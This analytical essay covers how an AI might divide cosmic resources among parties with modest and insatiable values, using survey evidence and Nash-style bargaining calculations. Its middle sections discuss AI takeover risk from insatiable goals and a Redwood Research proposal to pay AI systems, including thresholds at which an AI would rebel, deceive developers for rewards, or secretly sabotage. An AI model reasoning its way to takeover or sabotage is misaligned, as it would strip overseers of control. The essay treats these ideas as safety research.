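Carson (1997) points out in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that the questionnaires also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. A person who mainly wants the species to survive would see little difference between these figures. Carson also criticises quick surveys in shopping malls, where people have little reason to concentrate.

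A few enormous answers also distorted the averages. When Carson analysed the data without the highest and lowest answers, payments rose with the share of birds saved, from about $47 for a negligible share to about $64 for 2 percent. He still thinks the study should probably count as evidence of scope neglect.

David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered. Without the two largest answers, the average payments were $54, $62 and $88, so a hundred times as many birds raised the average by about 64 percent. Carson also lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of something and people offered significantly more for the larger amount.

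Those studies show that people usually notice size, but a payment would pass the test whether it rose slightly or in proportion to size. Almost two decades later, economists were still arguing about how large the response should be, when *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) responded to criteria that Desvousges and two co-authors had proposed.

Payments are a poor measure of how much people value very large amounts, because they are limited by what people can afford. If $80 is the right payment for 2,000 birds, strict proportionality requires $8,000 for 200,000. Many households couldn't pay that however much they cared, and even a total utilitarian with $100 to spare could offer only $100.

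Two of Carson's other examples show that people can put a low value on a larger amount of something without having lost interest in it. In one, people put a high value on a first rise in the level of California's Mono Lake and an even higher value on a second, but very little on a third, because it would have toppled many of the mineral towers for which the lake is famous. In the other, people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving 75 percent of them, probably because they didn't believe that anyone could save them all. A survey about billions of galaxies would face the same difficulty, since people might not believe that anyone could provide them.

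### Larger happy populations

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, avoided the problem of household budgets by asking which of two civilisations people would prefer to come into existence. In one experiment, 789 Americans compared civilisations that would last for millions of years and differ only in size, with the larger always having ten times as many people. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

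About half of them compared civilisations whose inhabitants all led happy lives. Everyone then compared civilisations whose inhabitants led exactly neutral lives, with equal happiness and unhappiness.

| Number of people | Happy lives | Neutral lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 |

On average, people preferred 10,000 happy inhabitants to 1,000, but they preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. The median ideal size they named for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people. If one star can support 10 billion people, as Bostrom assumes, that population would need less than a five-thousandth of a star.

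The ratings for neutral lives fall in much the same way, which suggests that many participants had a preferred size for a civilisation, whether or not its people were happy. Caviola and colleagues had told participants that each civilisation would have several Earth-like planets and no problems with overpopulation, and excluded anyone who didn't accept this. Several participants still mentioned overcrowding in their comments.

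The instructions also didn't rule out other civilisations. A person who thinks 1.5 million is the best size for a civilisation might want a billion civilisations of that size, just as someone who likes small towns might be glad that a country has thousands of them. Her values would then be insatiable overall, even though she wants each civilisation to stay small.

Other experiments in the paper point towards hungrier values. Participants judged a world of 10 billion people with neutral lives to be slightly better with one more very happy person in it, at 4.74 on a scale where 4 meant equally good. The same addition to an empty world scored 5.64. The benefit of another happy person shrank but didn't disappear. (Participants paid more attention to the size of unhappy populations, which affects what people with modest values will tolerate elsewhere.)

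Reflection also made people more favourable to larger populations. Caviola and colleagues asked 213 people to choose between a small population at the highest possible level of happiness and a larger one that was less happy per person but happier in total. They told some to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard. People answered on a scale where higher numbers favour the larger population. When the choice was between 1,000 people at level 100 and 100,000 people at level 70, the average answer was 3.51 in the first group and 4.21 in the second. When the larger population was a billion people at level 50, the averages were 2.91 and 3.55, so even the more reflective group preferred the 1,000.

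These questions are hard to grasp. In a related experiment, only 47 percent of participants recognised that the larger and smaller populations had the same total happiness. Reinstein, who summarised two outside evaluations of the paper, called it a strong start but wanted further work before anyone became confident about what people in general think. One evaluator had more basic doubts about whether such studies can be meaningful.

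An AI using these results would therefore have to choose between people's first reactions and their considered views. The modest shift towards totals suggests that it might find more resource-hungry values if it waited for people to reflect, though the experiment tested only a few minutes of thought.

### Selfish wants that keep growing

Selfish values, like altruistic ones, can be resource-hungry. According to Forethought, a purely selfish desire can coherently be linear in resources. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of herself as possible. She might also want more and more galaxies for her collection, or shrines in her honour.

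Nobody can buy most of these things now, which is one reason Forethought doubts that greater wealth will make people more generous. Advanced technology may give people new things to buy for themselves as quickly as it satisfies their existing wants.

Even a very large want can be satisfied with a small share of the available resources if it has a limit. If one star can support 10 billion people for 10 billion years, and its energy can be stored, it could keep one person alive for 10²⁰ years. Someone who wants to live for a trillion years needs only a hundred-millionth of the star's energy. They would be resource-hungry only if they valued every additional year as much as the one before.

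Some people want positional goods, which are valuable because others have less. Forethought's example is someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. If each rival cares only about her share of their combined art, both would be as satisfied with one galaxy each as with 10 billion each, since each would have half either way. Their wants can still look insatiable, because each would respond to the other by building more.

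A binding agreement could therefore limit both to one galaxy and leave the rest for other uses, without making either worse off. Without such an agreement, each would gain by taking another galaxy while the other kept only one. This solution fails if one of them wants to own more than everyone else combined.

Hungry values may spread even if they are uncommon now. Forethought notes that people who care about the distant future as much as the present tend to save more, so over time they may own a larger share of the world's wealth. They may also choose to have more children. Some will be altruists who want to help as many people as possible, but others might want to live as long as possible or spread a mistaken ideology. This process takes time, so it would have little effect if people soon decided how to divide the galaxies.

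### A limit on the value of the whole universe

Some people believe there is a limit to how good the universe can be, so that once it contains enough flourishing lives, more would add very little. This value may not be easy to satisfy if the limit applies to everything that exists, because it then also covers civilisations that humanity will never reach, and there may be a great many of them.

Call everything that humanity can reach one region. Suppose that flourishing civilisations elsewhere already fill a million regions of the same size, and that the value of N flourishing regions is

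N/(N + 1,000,000)

This value never exceeds 1, and the civilisations elsewhere have already brought it to 0.5. If humanity fills half of its region with flourishing lives, the value rises by about 0.000000125, and if it fills the whole region, by about 0.00000025. The first half of the region provides 50.00001 percent of the possible gain, so the value that a party with this view places on the resources it is bargaining over is almost perfectly linear.

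A short enough piece of any smooth curve looks straight. Humanity's region covers such a short piece of this curve that the slope falls by only about a millionth from one end to the other. Bargaining rules then stretch that piece to run from 0 to 1. Against a total utilitarian, this party would get about half of everything.

The argument is strongest when the curve bends slowly compared with the size of humanity's region. It weakens if the 1,000,000 in the formula is replaced by 0.001. If nobody else exists, humanity can then raise the value from 0 to 0.999, and half of the region is enough to provide 99.9 percent of that gain. If a million other regions are flourishing, humanity can add only about 10⁻¹⁵. Someone who thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that humanity is alone will therefore base her choices almost entirely on that possibility and be easy to satisfy.

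A party's values might instead have a sharp limit, so that it sees no improvement in the universe beyond the first thousand flourishing regions. If a million already exist, that party would have no use for the galaxies.

One way to keep such a view easy to satisfy is to apply its limit only to the difference humanity makes. What happens elsewhere then doesn't count, and a small amount of good may be enough. But this has a strange consequence when we are uncertain about the future of other civilisations.

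In a thought experiment, a distant civilisation has an even chance of flourishing in nine galaxies or in none. Humanity can choose a safe plan that makes one galaxy flourish in either case, or a backup plan that makes ten galaxies flourish if the other civilisation fails and none if that civilisation succeeds.

| Plan | Flourishing galaxies if the others succeed | Flourishing galaxies if the others fail |
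|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 10 | 1 |
| Backup plan | 9 | 10 |

Suppose someone is completely satisfied once humanity has added one flourishing galaxy. The safe plan is certain to do this, so it is worth 1 to her. The backup plan is worth only 0.5, because half the time humanity adds nothing. She therefore chooses the safe plan, even though it gives the universe an even chance of 10 or 1 flourishing galaxies in total, while the backup plan gives it an even chance of 10 or 9. She accepts worse prospects for the universe to be sure that humanity makes a difference.

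The argument from a large universe makes some impartial moral views more resource-hungry than they first appear, but it doesn't apply to attachments to particular people and places. The family-minded person wants her own family and community to do well, and a happy family in another galaxy brings her no closer to that.

### One insatiable want

AI systems might have stranger values than people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI probably could never have enough. They discuss this in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

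A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but her desire for oxygen is satiable, so she doesn't start hoarding it once she can breathe again. If she also wants to make the world better and never runs out of ways to do it, her desires taken together are insatiable. Similarly, a single nuclear power plant might satisfy nearly all of an AI's goals, but the AI could still want the rest of the universe to pursue the one that remains.

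The more goals an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one will be resource-hungry. If it had 20 unrelated goals, each with a 90 percent chance of being satiable, the chance that all of them were satiable would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with only one simple goal might never stop wanting more resources. If it wanted to paint a particular car red, it could keep using resources to become more certain that the car was red and build defences against anyone who might repaint it. An AI that wanted to protect something until the end of time might gather matter to fend off aliens who could arrive in millions of years.

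An AI with this kind of doubt would always accept more resources, but it wouldn't necessarily give up much to get them. Suppose each unit of effort halves the remaining chance that the car isn't red. After 40 units, that chance is about one in a trillion. Everything else in the universe could raise the chance that the car is red by at most that much, so the AI would refuse any gamble that put the car at greater risk. Defending the car against aliens might take more resources, because the AI wouldn't know how strong they were.

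Whether such a weak want is dangerous depends on what the AI has to give up to satisfy it. The second party in the opening table would leave humans alone if it already had what it mainly wants and they had a 1 percent chance of defeating it, because it accepts a risk of only 0.1 percent. An AI that was certain to win would not have this reason to leave them alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares have this second situation in mind. They compare it to the fate of chimpanzees, which are endangered even though few people wish them harm. People want land and wood, and they can take the chimpanzees' forests without giving up any territory of their own. An AI could likewise use both the Earth and everything beyond it. The AI would give up little by sparing humanity, but it would still need a reason to do so.

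Even an AI with linear values could leave the sun's matter and energy to humans if it also had a very slight wish to leave humans alone. The sun is one of about 10²² stars within reach, so the AI would lose only about 10⁻²² of its greatest possible utility, and the wish would outweigh that loss. The loss is larger, however, if building on Earth is the AI's quickest route to everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI's interest in keeping humans around would turn out well for humans.

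They also think that an AI whose wants really are limited could be dangerous. It might be content with one galaxy but want ours. It might fear that humans would build a rival AI. Or it might ruin the Earth while getting a few solar systems, because the Earth is where it starts.

### Giving AI systems the cheap things they want

For weaker AI systems, the risk of failure could be a strong reason to cooperate. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that developers should take advantage of this. Training may leave an AI with preferences that nobody intended, and some of them could take very few resources to satisfy. For example, if an AI wants a high score for its work, its developers can give it one.

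The post compares such preferences to hunger. Being hungry doesn't make someone a bad person, but almost anyone would lie or steal if there were no other way to eat. An AI that can get a high score only by deceiving its developers has a similar reason to deceive them. If it gets the score anyway unless someone catches it doing something dangerous, it gains little from deception and could lose nearly everything it wants.

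Suppose developers offer an AI 99 percent of what it most wants, and it expects to get nothing if it tries to seize control and fails. If it fully trusts the offer, it should rebel only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. If it thinks there is a 95 percent chance the developers will keep their promise, the threshold falls to 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 percent. If it thinks that chance is 50 percent, the threshold is just under 50 percent. An AI that receives no such offer and gets 20 percent of what it wants from ordinary work would rebel if its chance of success were above 20 percent.

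Trust is therefore essential but may be hard to establish. Developers control so much of what an AI believes that the AI could reasonably suspect them of planting its memories of past payments. It might also expect them to stop paying once they no longer need its cooperation.

Redwood Research acknowledges other difficulties. A satisfied AI might put less effort into its work. Developers could train it to try harder, but the training might also make it care less about what they give it or want more. Some preferences that take many resources to satisfy also look like ones that take few. For example, an AI that wants high scores because they will bring it lasting power can look like one that wants them for their own sake, but only the second is easy to satisfy.

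The proposal could even backfire if an AI also has a more ambitious goal. In the post's example, preferences that take few resources to satisfy make up 90 percent of an AI's motivation, and a desire for power makes up the other 10 percent. Once the developers have satisfied those preferences, the desire for power may guide nearly everything the AI does.

The AI would still have a lot to lose. If payments give it 99 percent of the part of its values that takes few resources to satisfy, and nothing of the rest, cooperation is worth 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. It would attempt an open takeover only if it had more than an 89 percent chance of success. But secret sabotage might carry almost no risk of losing the payments, in which case even a small desire for power could motivate it.

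Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely. It mainly hopes to get more honest help, especially with safety research that people find hard to check, from AI systems that mostly want to be useful and can't yet overpower their developers. An AI far more capable than humanity might be almost certain that a takeover would succeed. One weak but insatiable desire could then be enough to make it try, even if its developers had kept every promise.

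## What if modest values object to how the rest is used?

A person can need very little for herself and still be hard to satisfy, because she minds what other people do. In the standard case, the family-minded person doesn't care what happens to the other 99 percent of resources. But suppose she wants no suffering anywhere. She could live happily on one planet, but a galaxy of suffering minds would trouble her, however far away. Epsilon-magnanimity doesn't help her, because it covers only values that nobody directly opposes.

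### What people might want to prevent

Some writers on space ethics want to leave other worlds as they are. Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, describes a rule proposed by Woodruff Sullivan, which forbids physical or biological harm to any planetary body. Sullivan regards each one as a project of nature that human interference would spoil. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck have a milder proposal, a system of planetary parks that would protect selected places. (Likavčan himself rejects the picture of space as untouched wilderness.)

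Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, would set aside seven-eighths of the Solar System's exploitable material for as long as the economy grows exponentially, mainly to avoid running out. If the use of new materials grows by 3.5 percent a year, it doubles every 20 years, so a civilisation that has used one-eighth would use up the rest in 60 years. Someone who holds their view for this reason could drop it once growth was under control, but Sullivan's rule would still apply.

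Setting aside seven-eighths of one planetary system would remove almost nothing from a bargain over 10²² stars. But if Sullivan's rule applied to every planet within reach, the total utilitarian would lose most of the solid matter he might build with.

Other objections concern digital minds. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computations that are wrong in themselves, for example because someone is mistreating sentient minds within them. Such minds could take few resources to create in vast numbers and be hard to notice, since they might run inside a processor and have no face or voice. One person might object only to mistreating digital minds, and another to creating them at all.

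Objectors can also conflict with each other. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve Earth's ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, and animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering. Both groups care about what happens on Earth, so offering them distant galaxies would not settle their dispute.

### The price of an objection

Let y be the fraction of all resources that goes to the use the objector opposes. Her utility is 1 − y, and she wants nothing for herself. The hungry party gets 1 per unit of resources from that use and h per unit from his next best use, which she doesn't mind. If both have a utility of 0 without a deal, the Nash product is

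(1 − y) × (y + h(1 − y))

As y rises, the product changes at the rate 1 − 2h − 2(1 − h)y. Setting this to zero gives

y = (1 − 2h) / (2(1 − h))

If h is at least one half, the product never increases as y increases, so it is largest when y is 0. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires both parties to be equally satisfied, which gives y = (1 − h)/(2 − h).

| Value of the next best use (h) | Off limits to the opposed use, Nash | Hungry party's satisfaction, Nash | Off limits to the opposed use, Kalai-Smorodinsky | Satisfaction of both, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
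|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 90% | 91% | 91% |

Under the Nash bargaining solution, the objector's satisfaction equals the percentage in the second column. The resource-hungry party loses 1 percent of what he wants to a party who wants 1 percent of resources for herself, but he can lose half to one who wants nothing for herself and opposes his favourite use of resources.

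The hungry party gains nothing from a better alternative until h passes one half, because as h rises, the bargain lets him put a smaller share of resources to his favourite use. This gives him a reason to hide his alternatives. If h is really 0.4, an honest bargain leaves him 50 percent satisfied. If he claims that h is 0, he gets half of all resources for his favourite use and can secretly put the other half to his next best one, leaving him 70 percent satisfied.

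The value of h depends heavily on what the objector opposes. If she opposes all digital minds, the total utilitarian's next best use is to support biological humans instead. On Bostrom's figures, h is then 10³⁵/10⁵⁸, or 10⁻²³, so half of all resources are off limits to digital minds. If she opposes only suffering digital minds, and preventing their suffering would reduce the number of happy ones by 10 percent, then h is 0.9. The Nash rule would prohibit the suffering everywhere, and the total utilitarian would still get 90 percent of what he wants.

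These results assume that she considers having no deal as bad as putting all the resources to the use she opposes. If the resources would lie idle without a deal, she would already have everything she wanted and could refuse any deal that allowed that use at all.

### Absolute objections and mild ones

For some people, a single violation is as bad as a universe full of them. Such a person has a utility of 1 if y is 0, and 0 otherwise. Reserving half of the galaxies does nothing for her, so the only useful compromise is a lottery. If the rule prohibits the opposed use with probability q, the Nash product is

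q × (qh + 1 − q)

It peaks at q = 1/(2(1 − h)), or at 1 if h is one half or more. The probabilities match the shares in the table. The chance of prohibition is one half when h is 0, two thirds when h is 0.25, and 1 when h is 0.5 or more.

Many objections are much milder. Suppose the family-minded person's own 1 percent makes up 80 percent of what she cares about, and her objection makes up the other 20 percent. Once she has her 1 percent, her utility is 1 − 0.2y. If the hungry party has no other use for resources, the product is

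(1 − 0.2y) × y

which would keep growing until y reached 2.5. Since y cannot exceed 0.99, her objection has no effect. It would have to make up slightly more than half of what she cares about before the Nash rule put anything off limits. A mild objection can still succeed if the hungry party has a good alternative. With the same 20 percent weight, the rule prohibits the opposed use entirely once h reaches about 0.83.

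Mild objections become far more powerful when many people share them. In the example of 8 billion people dividing 20 billion galaxies, suppose the 80 million hungry people all want a use that the other 7.92 billion oppose, and have no alternative. If the objection makes up a fraction b of what each objector cares about, the Nash rule sets y at 0.01/b, or at practically everything if 0.01/b is 1 or more.

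| Weight of the objection for each objector | Share allowed for the opposed use | Galaxies per hungry person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 5% | 12.5 |
| 2% | 50% | 125 |
| 1% or less | Practically everything | 250 |

A prohibition benefits all 7.92 billion objectors at once, whereas a galaxy that one hungry person owns benefits only that person. The hungry got 250 galaxies each in the earlier calculation because most people wanted so little for themselves. If those people also mildly dislike what the hungry would build, the hungry lose most of that advantage.

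### Counting goods and bads

MacAskill and Moorhouse find a similar strictness in moral views that seem easy to satisfy. They consider views that set a fairly low limit on how much value humanity can add to the universe. Such a view has to combine goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering, and how it combines them matters a great deal.

A bounded view could count goods and bads separately, applying one limit to the value of all the goods and another to the disvalue of all the bads, then subtracting. Or it could count them jointly, subtracting the bads from the goods and applying the limit to what remains. Suppose r star systems' worth of goods has a value of r/(r + 1), and the same amount of bads has a value of -r/(r + 1). A common-sense utopia around one star is then worth 0.5, half of the maximum.

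Suppose humanity has settled all 10²² stars but puts a small part of its resources to bad uses. The values in the table are rounded.

| Part of all resources devoted to bads | Value, counted separately | Value, counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One part in 10²² | 0.5 | 1 |
| One part in 10²⁰ | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 percent | 0 | 1 |
| Half | 0 | 0 |

If goods and bads are counted separately, a single star system's worth of bads, or one part in 10²², cancels half of the maximum value. The goods are already as close to their limit as they can get and cannot make up for the loss, so the future is worth just under half of its possible value. The same fraction of the world's present wealth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, would be about four-millionths of a cent.

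Even smaller amounts of bads are enough if the worst futures are worse than the best ones are good. The disvalue of bads might have no limit, since a dystopia seems twice as bad when it is twice as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such views may favour extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

In a bargain, someone who counts goods and bads separately objects almost absolutely to suffering. She needs only a few star systems for the good things she values, but she loses 99 percent of her utility if there is a hundred systems' worth of suffering anywhere within reach. If the resource-hungry party can eliminate all suffering while keeping at least half of what he wants, the Nash rule requires him to do so.

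Joint counting makes her much easier to satisfy. She may not need any resources of her own, because the total utilitarian's happy galaxies count as goods for her too. But this has a strange consequence, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "scale tipping". If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel a million galaxies of flourishing, the total is 0, the same as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star raises it to 0.5, and nine such utopias raise it to 0.9. It is hard to believe that adding nine star systems could take a future with a million galaxies of suffering from no better than extinction to close to the best possible.

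MacAskill and Moorhouse find separate counting more natural, and conclude that few plausible moral views are easy to satisfy. A defender of separate counting could raise both limits until a few bad star systems hardly mattered, but her value would then become resource-hungry, because she would need far more goods to approach the upper limit.

This argument applies to views about the value of everything humanity does. A person who cares only about her own community doesn't count distant suffering against nearby happiness. The more impartial a person's modest values are, the more likely she is to object to how others use their galaxies.

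### Uses that satisfy both sides

If the modest party objects to how the hungry party uses his resources, the hungry party loses little as long as he can find another use that he values nearly as much. Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other. Such a shared use is a hybrid good, like the society of blissful and wise beings in the earlier example.

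Suppose that each party values its own favourite use at 1 and the other's favourite at 0. The Nash rule devotes everything to a hybrid use if each party values it at 0.5 or more. If one party values the hybrid at less than 0.5, some resources go to that party's favourite use instead. For example, if the first party values the hybrid at 0.9 and the second values it at 0.4, five-sixths of resources go to the hybrid and one-sixth to the second party's favourite, which leaves the first party 75 percent satisfied and the second 50 percent.

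Tomasik's two groups might accept ecosystems that look and work as they do now but whose animals feel no pain. If both groups considered this at least half as good as getting their way completely, the rule would select it for the whole Earth. But some deep ecologists might consider such ecosystems fake and almost worthless.

Hybrids are harder to find when a hungry party is particular about what it wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that, on a linear view, very few uses of resources are even half as good as the best one. They cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

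People's memories of intensity are weak evidence about the value of galaxies. Still, if h is usually well below one half, a strong objection to a hungry party's favourite use will mean large losses for both sides. Objections to side effects may be easier to meet. A total utilitarian who wants happy minds doesn't value the suffering of the others, so he may be able to remove it while giving up little of what he wants.

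### Objections to what happens out of sight

The designers could also tell the AI to ignore some objections. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reviews a long dispute about whether public policy should ignore some objections too.

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a small minority was present upset them. A policy that maximised total satisfaction might then remove the minority. R. M. Hare replied that nobody's prejudices are strong enough for this to happen in practice. Chang answers that they needn't be very strong, because a large enough majority can outweigh the minority's suffering however mild each person's prejudice is.

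The Nash rule has a milder form of this weakness. The minority always gets something, since the product would otherwise be zero. But it can still lose most of what it would otherwise get because the majority mildly disapproves, as in the population of 8 billion.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin proposed counting personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and ignoring external preferences, which concern what other people get. For example, a white applicant to a segregated law school might support segregation out of a personal preference for better chances of admission, or out of an external preference because he despises Black people.

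Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is double counting, since a person's chance of getting what she wants then depends partly on how much others respect or like her. H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring them is undercounting, because it denies equal weight to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is supposed to prove, but reaches a conclusion similar to Dworkin's. Chang argues that we should count everyone's preferences because everyone deserves equal concern, so we have no reason to count preferences that deny others this concern.

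On Dworkin's test, the wish that no digital minds exist in a galaxy one will never visit is external. Chang would still count a person's moral feelings about her own life, such as a wish not to encounter pornography in public. By the same reasoning, the objector could ask for a region around her home without digital minds, which would take few resources, but she could not ask for their absence everywhere.

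A rule this broad would disqualify almost everyone in the bargain. The total utilitarian wants galaxies for the sake of the people who will live in them, so his preference is external too. The family-minded person's wish for her children to do well is also external, since Dworkin excluded special concern for particular people as well. If the AI ignored her objection but counted his plans, it would be applying the test only to her.

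John Harsanyi at first suggested a narrower exclusion that would have ignored sadism, envy, resentment and malice but counted people's concern for family and friends. He later accepted Dworkin's broader rule. Under the narrower rule, an objection to suffering counts, but a wish to be rid of a despised group does not. An objection to all digital minds would count if it came from fear that they would suffer, but not if it came from contempt for them.

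Objections to suffering also differ from most external preferences because the victims may have no other representative. Dworkin could ignore a bystander's sympathy for the victims of discrimination because the victims' own preferences counted directly. A mind that someone plans to create and mistreat does not exist when the parties bargain, so nobody represents that mind if the AI ignores everyone who objects on its behalf. The designers could instead give possible minds their own representative, but they would have to decide which possible minds to include.

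Ignoring external preferences completely would also rule out deals that both sides want. In *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015), Victoria cares a great deal about animals and Paul cares about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Her preference about what Paul eats is external, but both of them like this arrangement better than what they did before.

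Chang resolves such conflicts by giving people rights they can trade away. Paul has a right to eat meat, so Victoria's disapproval cannot stop him, but she can pay him not to. If shares were also fixed, the total utilitarian could build what he likes in his half of the galaxies unless the objector offered him something better.

Suppose his next best use of resources is worth 0.25 times as much to him as his favourite use, which she opposes. Without a deal, he puts his half to his favourite use and she leaves her half empty, so each is 50 percent satisfied. She can let him put her half to his next best use if he gives up some of his favourite use on his own half. The Nash rule, applied to their gains from this trade, places 58 percent of all resources off limits to his favourite use, compared with 67 percent when neither party owned anything.

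This seems a reasonable way to settle an objection to harmless digital minds or to building on empty planets, but it is much less attractive when the objection is to torture. Few people think a victim's safety should depend on whether a sympathetic stranger can afford to buy it, and such payments could also encourage threats, which endanger any bargain. Banning torture before any trading began would avoid both problems, but the parties would have to accept one objection as binding on everyone's share.

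## How timing and the outcome without a deal change the shares

In most of the calculations so far, neither party owns anything until they reach a deal. Forethought points out that Nash bargaining could treat the same people very differently if it took place after they had become rich. Today, many people could get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of. Once they have those goods, they may want more resources for some other purpose that a small share will not satisfy.

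Economists call such preferences quasilinear, and Forethought writes them as f(x) + y. Here x is something whose value levels off, such as spending on oneself, and y is something whose value keeps growing in proportion to the amount spent, such as spending on others. The family-minded person would have such preferences if she also wanted as many nature reserves as possible, but cared about them far less than about her community.

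### Before and after everyone is rich

Let e be the strength of this weak linear want. To keep the formula simple, all her resources count towards it, so that her utility from a share x is

x/0.01 + ex for shares up to 1 percent, and 1 + ex for anything beyond.

Her main wants are worth 1 in total, and owning everything would add e to that.

If neither party has anything without a deal, the Nash product for shares above 1 percent is

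(1 + ex) × (1 − x)

As x rises, the product changes at the rate e − 1 − 2ex. When e is 1 or less, the rate is negative, so she gets only 1 percent. When e is larger, the product peaks at x = (e − 1)/(2e), and she gets that share if it is more than 1 percent. At e = 2, she gets 25 percent. Her want for reserves therefore doesn't increase her share until it is slightly stronger than all her other wants together.

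Now suppose that each party already owns 1 percent before the bargain and keeps it if they fail to agree. Her utility without a deal is 1 + 0.01e and his is 0.01, so the product of their gains is

e(x − 0.01) × (0.99 − x)

This expression is largest when she gets half of all resources. Since e only multiplies the whole expression, her share is the same whether e is 2 or a trillionth.

| Strength of the linear want (e) | Her share if neither owns anything, Nash | Her share if neither owns anything, Kalai-Smorodinsky | Her share if each already owns 1%, either rule |
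|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.99% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 50% |

The two rules agree in the last column because both parties value further resources linearly. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* notes that a resource valued this way makes many bargaining solutions agree. In the early bargain, it takes a much weaker desire for more resources to raise her share under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule than under the Nash rule. With e at 0.1, a share of 1 percent gives her only 91 percent of what she would get from owning everything, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule raises her share until both parties are equally satisfied.

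Under the Nash rule, her share jumps from 1 percent to 50 at the very end of her enrichment. Suppose both parties own the same small amount without a deal, and it leaves a fraction m of her main wants unmet. She then gets the larger of 1 percent and

(e − m) / (2e)

When e is 0.001, she gets no more than 1 percent until she has met about 99.9 percent of her main wants. She gets 25 percent when she has met 99.95 percent of them, and 50 percent when she has met them all.

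The same thing happens on a larger scale when 8 billion people divide 20 billion galaxies. If they start with nothing, the Nash rule gives each of the 80 million hungry people 250 galaxies and each satiable person one star. A weak linear want doesn't change this, because the satiable people would get more only if owning all the galaxies were worth at least 80 million times as much to each of them as the star. But if everyone already has a star, and every satiable person has some linear want, however weak, the rule gives everyone 2.5 galaxies, which is 99 percent less than each hungry person gets when people start with nothing.

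### Which of the two bargains is fair

With e at 0.001, the early bargain leaves the family-minded person 99.90 percent satisfied and the total utilitarian 99 percent satisfied. The late bargain leaves her 99.95 percent satisfied and him 50 percent. Anyone who values bargaining because it meets modest wants while taking little from others should call the early bargain fair, since the late one takes another 49 percent of all resources from him and raises her satisfaction by only 0.05 percentage points. The total utilitarian will agree, because the late bargain would put half the galaxies into reserves that their owner hardly cares about.

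People who think that bargaining penalises modest parties have more reason to favour the late bargain, but their case depends on the size of e. If e is 1, bargaining early rather than late lowers her satisfaction substantially, from 75 percent to 50.5 percent, and raises his from 50 percent to 99 percent.

The late bargain also produces the even split that advocates of fixed equal shares want, but only because the parties arrived with equal amounts. If he had arrived with 9 percent and she with 1, they would have split the other 90 percent equally, leaving her with 46 percent and him with 54. An advocate of fixed shares would first ask whether he was entitled to his 9 percent.

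The disagreement is about whether her first 1 percent is a benefit of the deal. In the early bargain it is, and it is such a large benefit by her standards that the rule gives her nothing more. In the late bargain she already owns it, so neither of them has gained anything from the negotiation when they start dividing the remaining 98 percent. She could say that nobody else has to count property they already own as part of their gains from the deal. He could reply that her 1 percent came from the same stock of resources they are now dividing, and that she is asking the AI to ignore this.

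Forethought suggests one reason to decide early. Nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, so people might now accept a procedure that some of them would reject once they knew. Take someone who has an even chance of turning out like the family-minded person, with e at 0.001, or like the total utilitarian. Her expected satisfaction is

½ × 0.999 + ½ × 0.99 ≈ 0.99

from the early bargain and

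½ × 0.9995 + ½ × 0.5 ≈ 0.75

from the late one. This assumes that full satisfaction counts equally whichever kind of person she becomes, but the assumption would have to be badly wrong to change her choice. She would prefer the late bargain only if the satisfaction of her modest self counted about 1,000 times as much.

Someone who already knows that her values are modest has the opposite incentive. She does best to meet her main wants through ordinary work and trade before agreeing to a bargain over the rest. The total utilitarian would want to start bargaining before she has met those wants.

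### One bargain or several

The designers could try to avoid the question of timing by holding a single bargain over everything. But an AI won't reach all the galaxies at once, and people may want to settle some matters before others. Suppose the parties start with nothing, divide part of the resources first, and treat that agreement as the disagreement point when they divide the rest. With e at 0.001, the Nash rule gives these results:

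| Resources in the first bargain | Her share of the first bargain's resources | Her final share of everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Half | 1% |
| 2% | Half | 50% |
| 10% | One tenth | 46% |
| 50% | One fiftieth | 26% |
| 100% | One hundredth | 1% |

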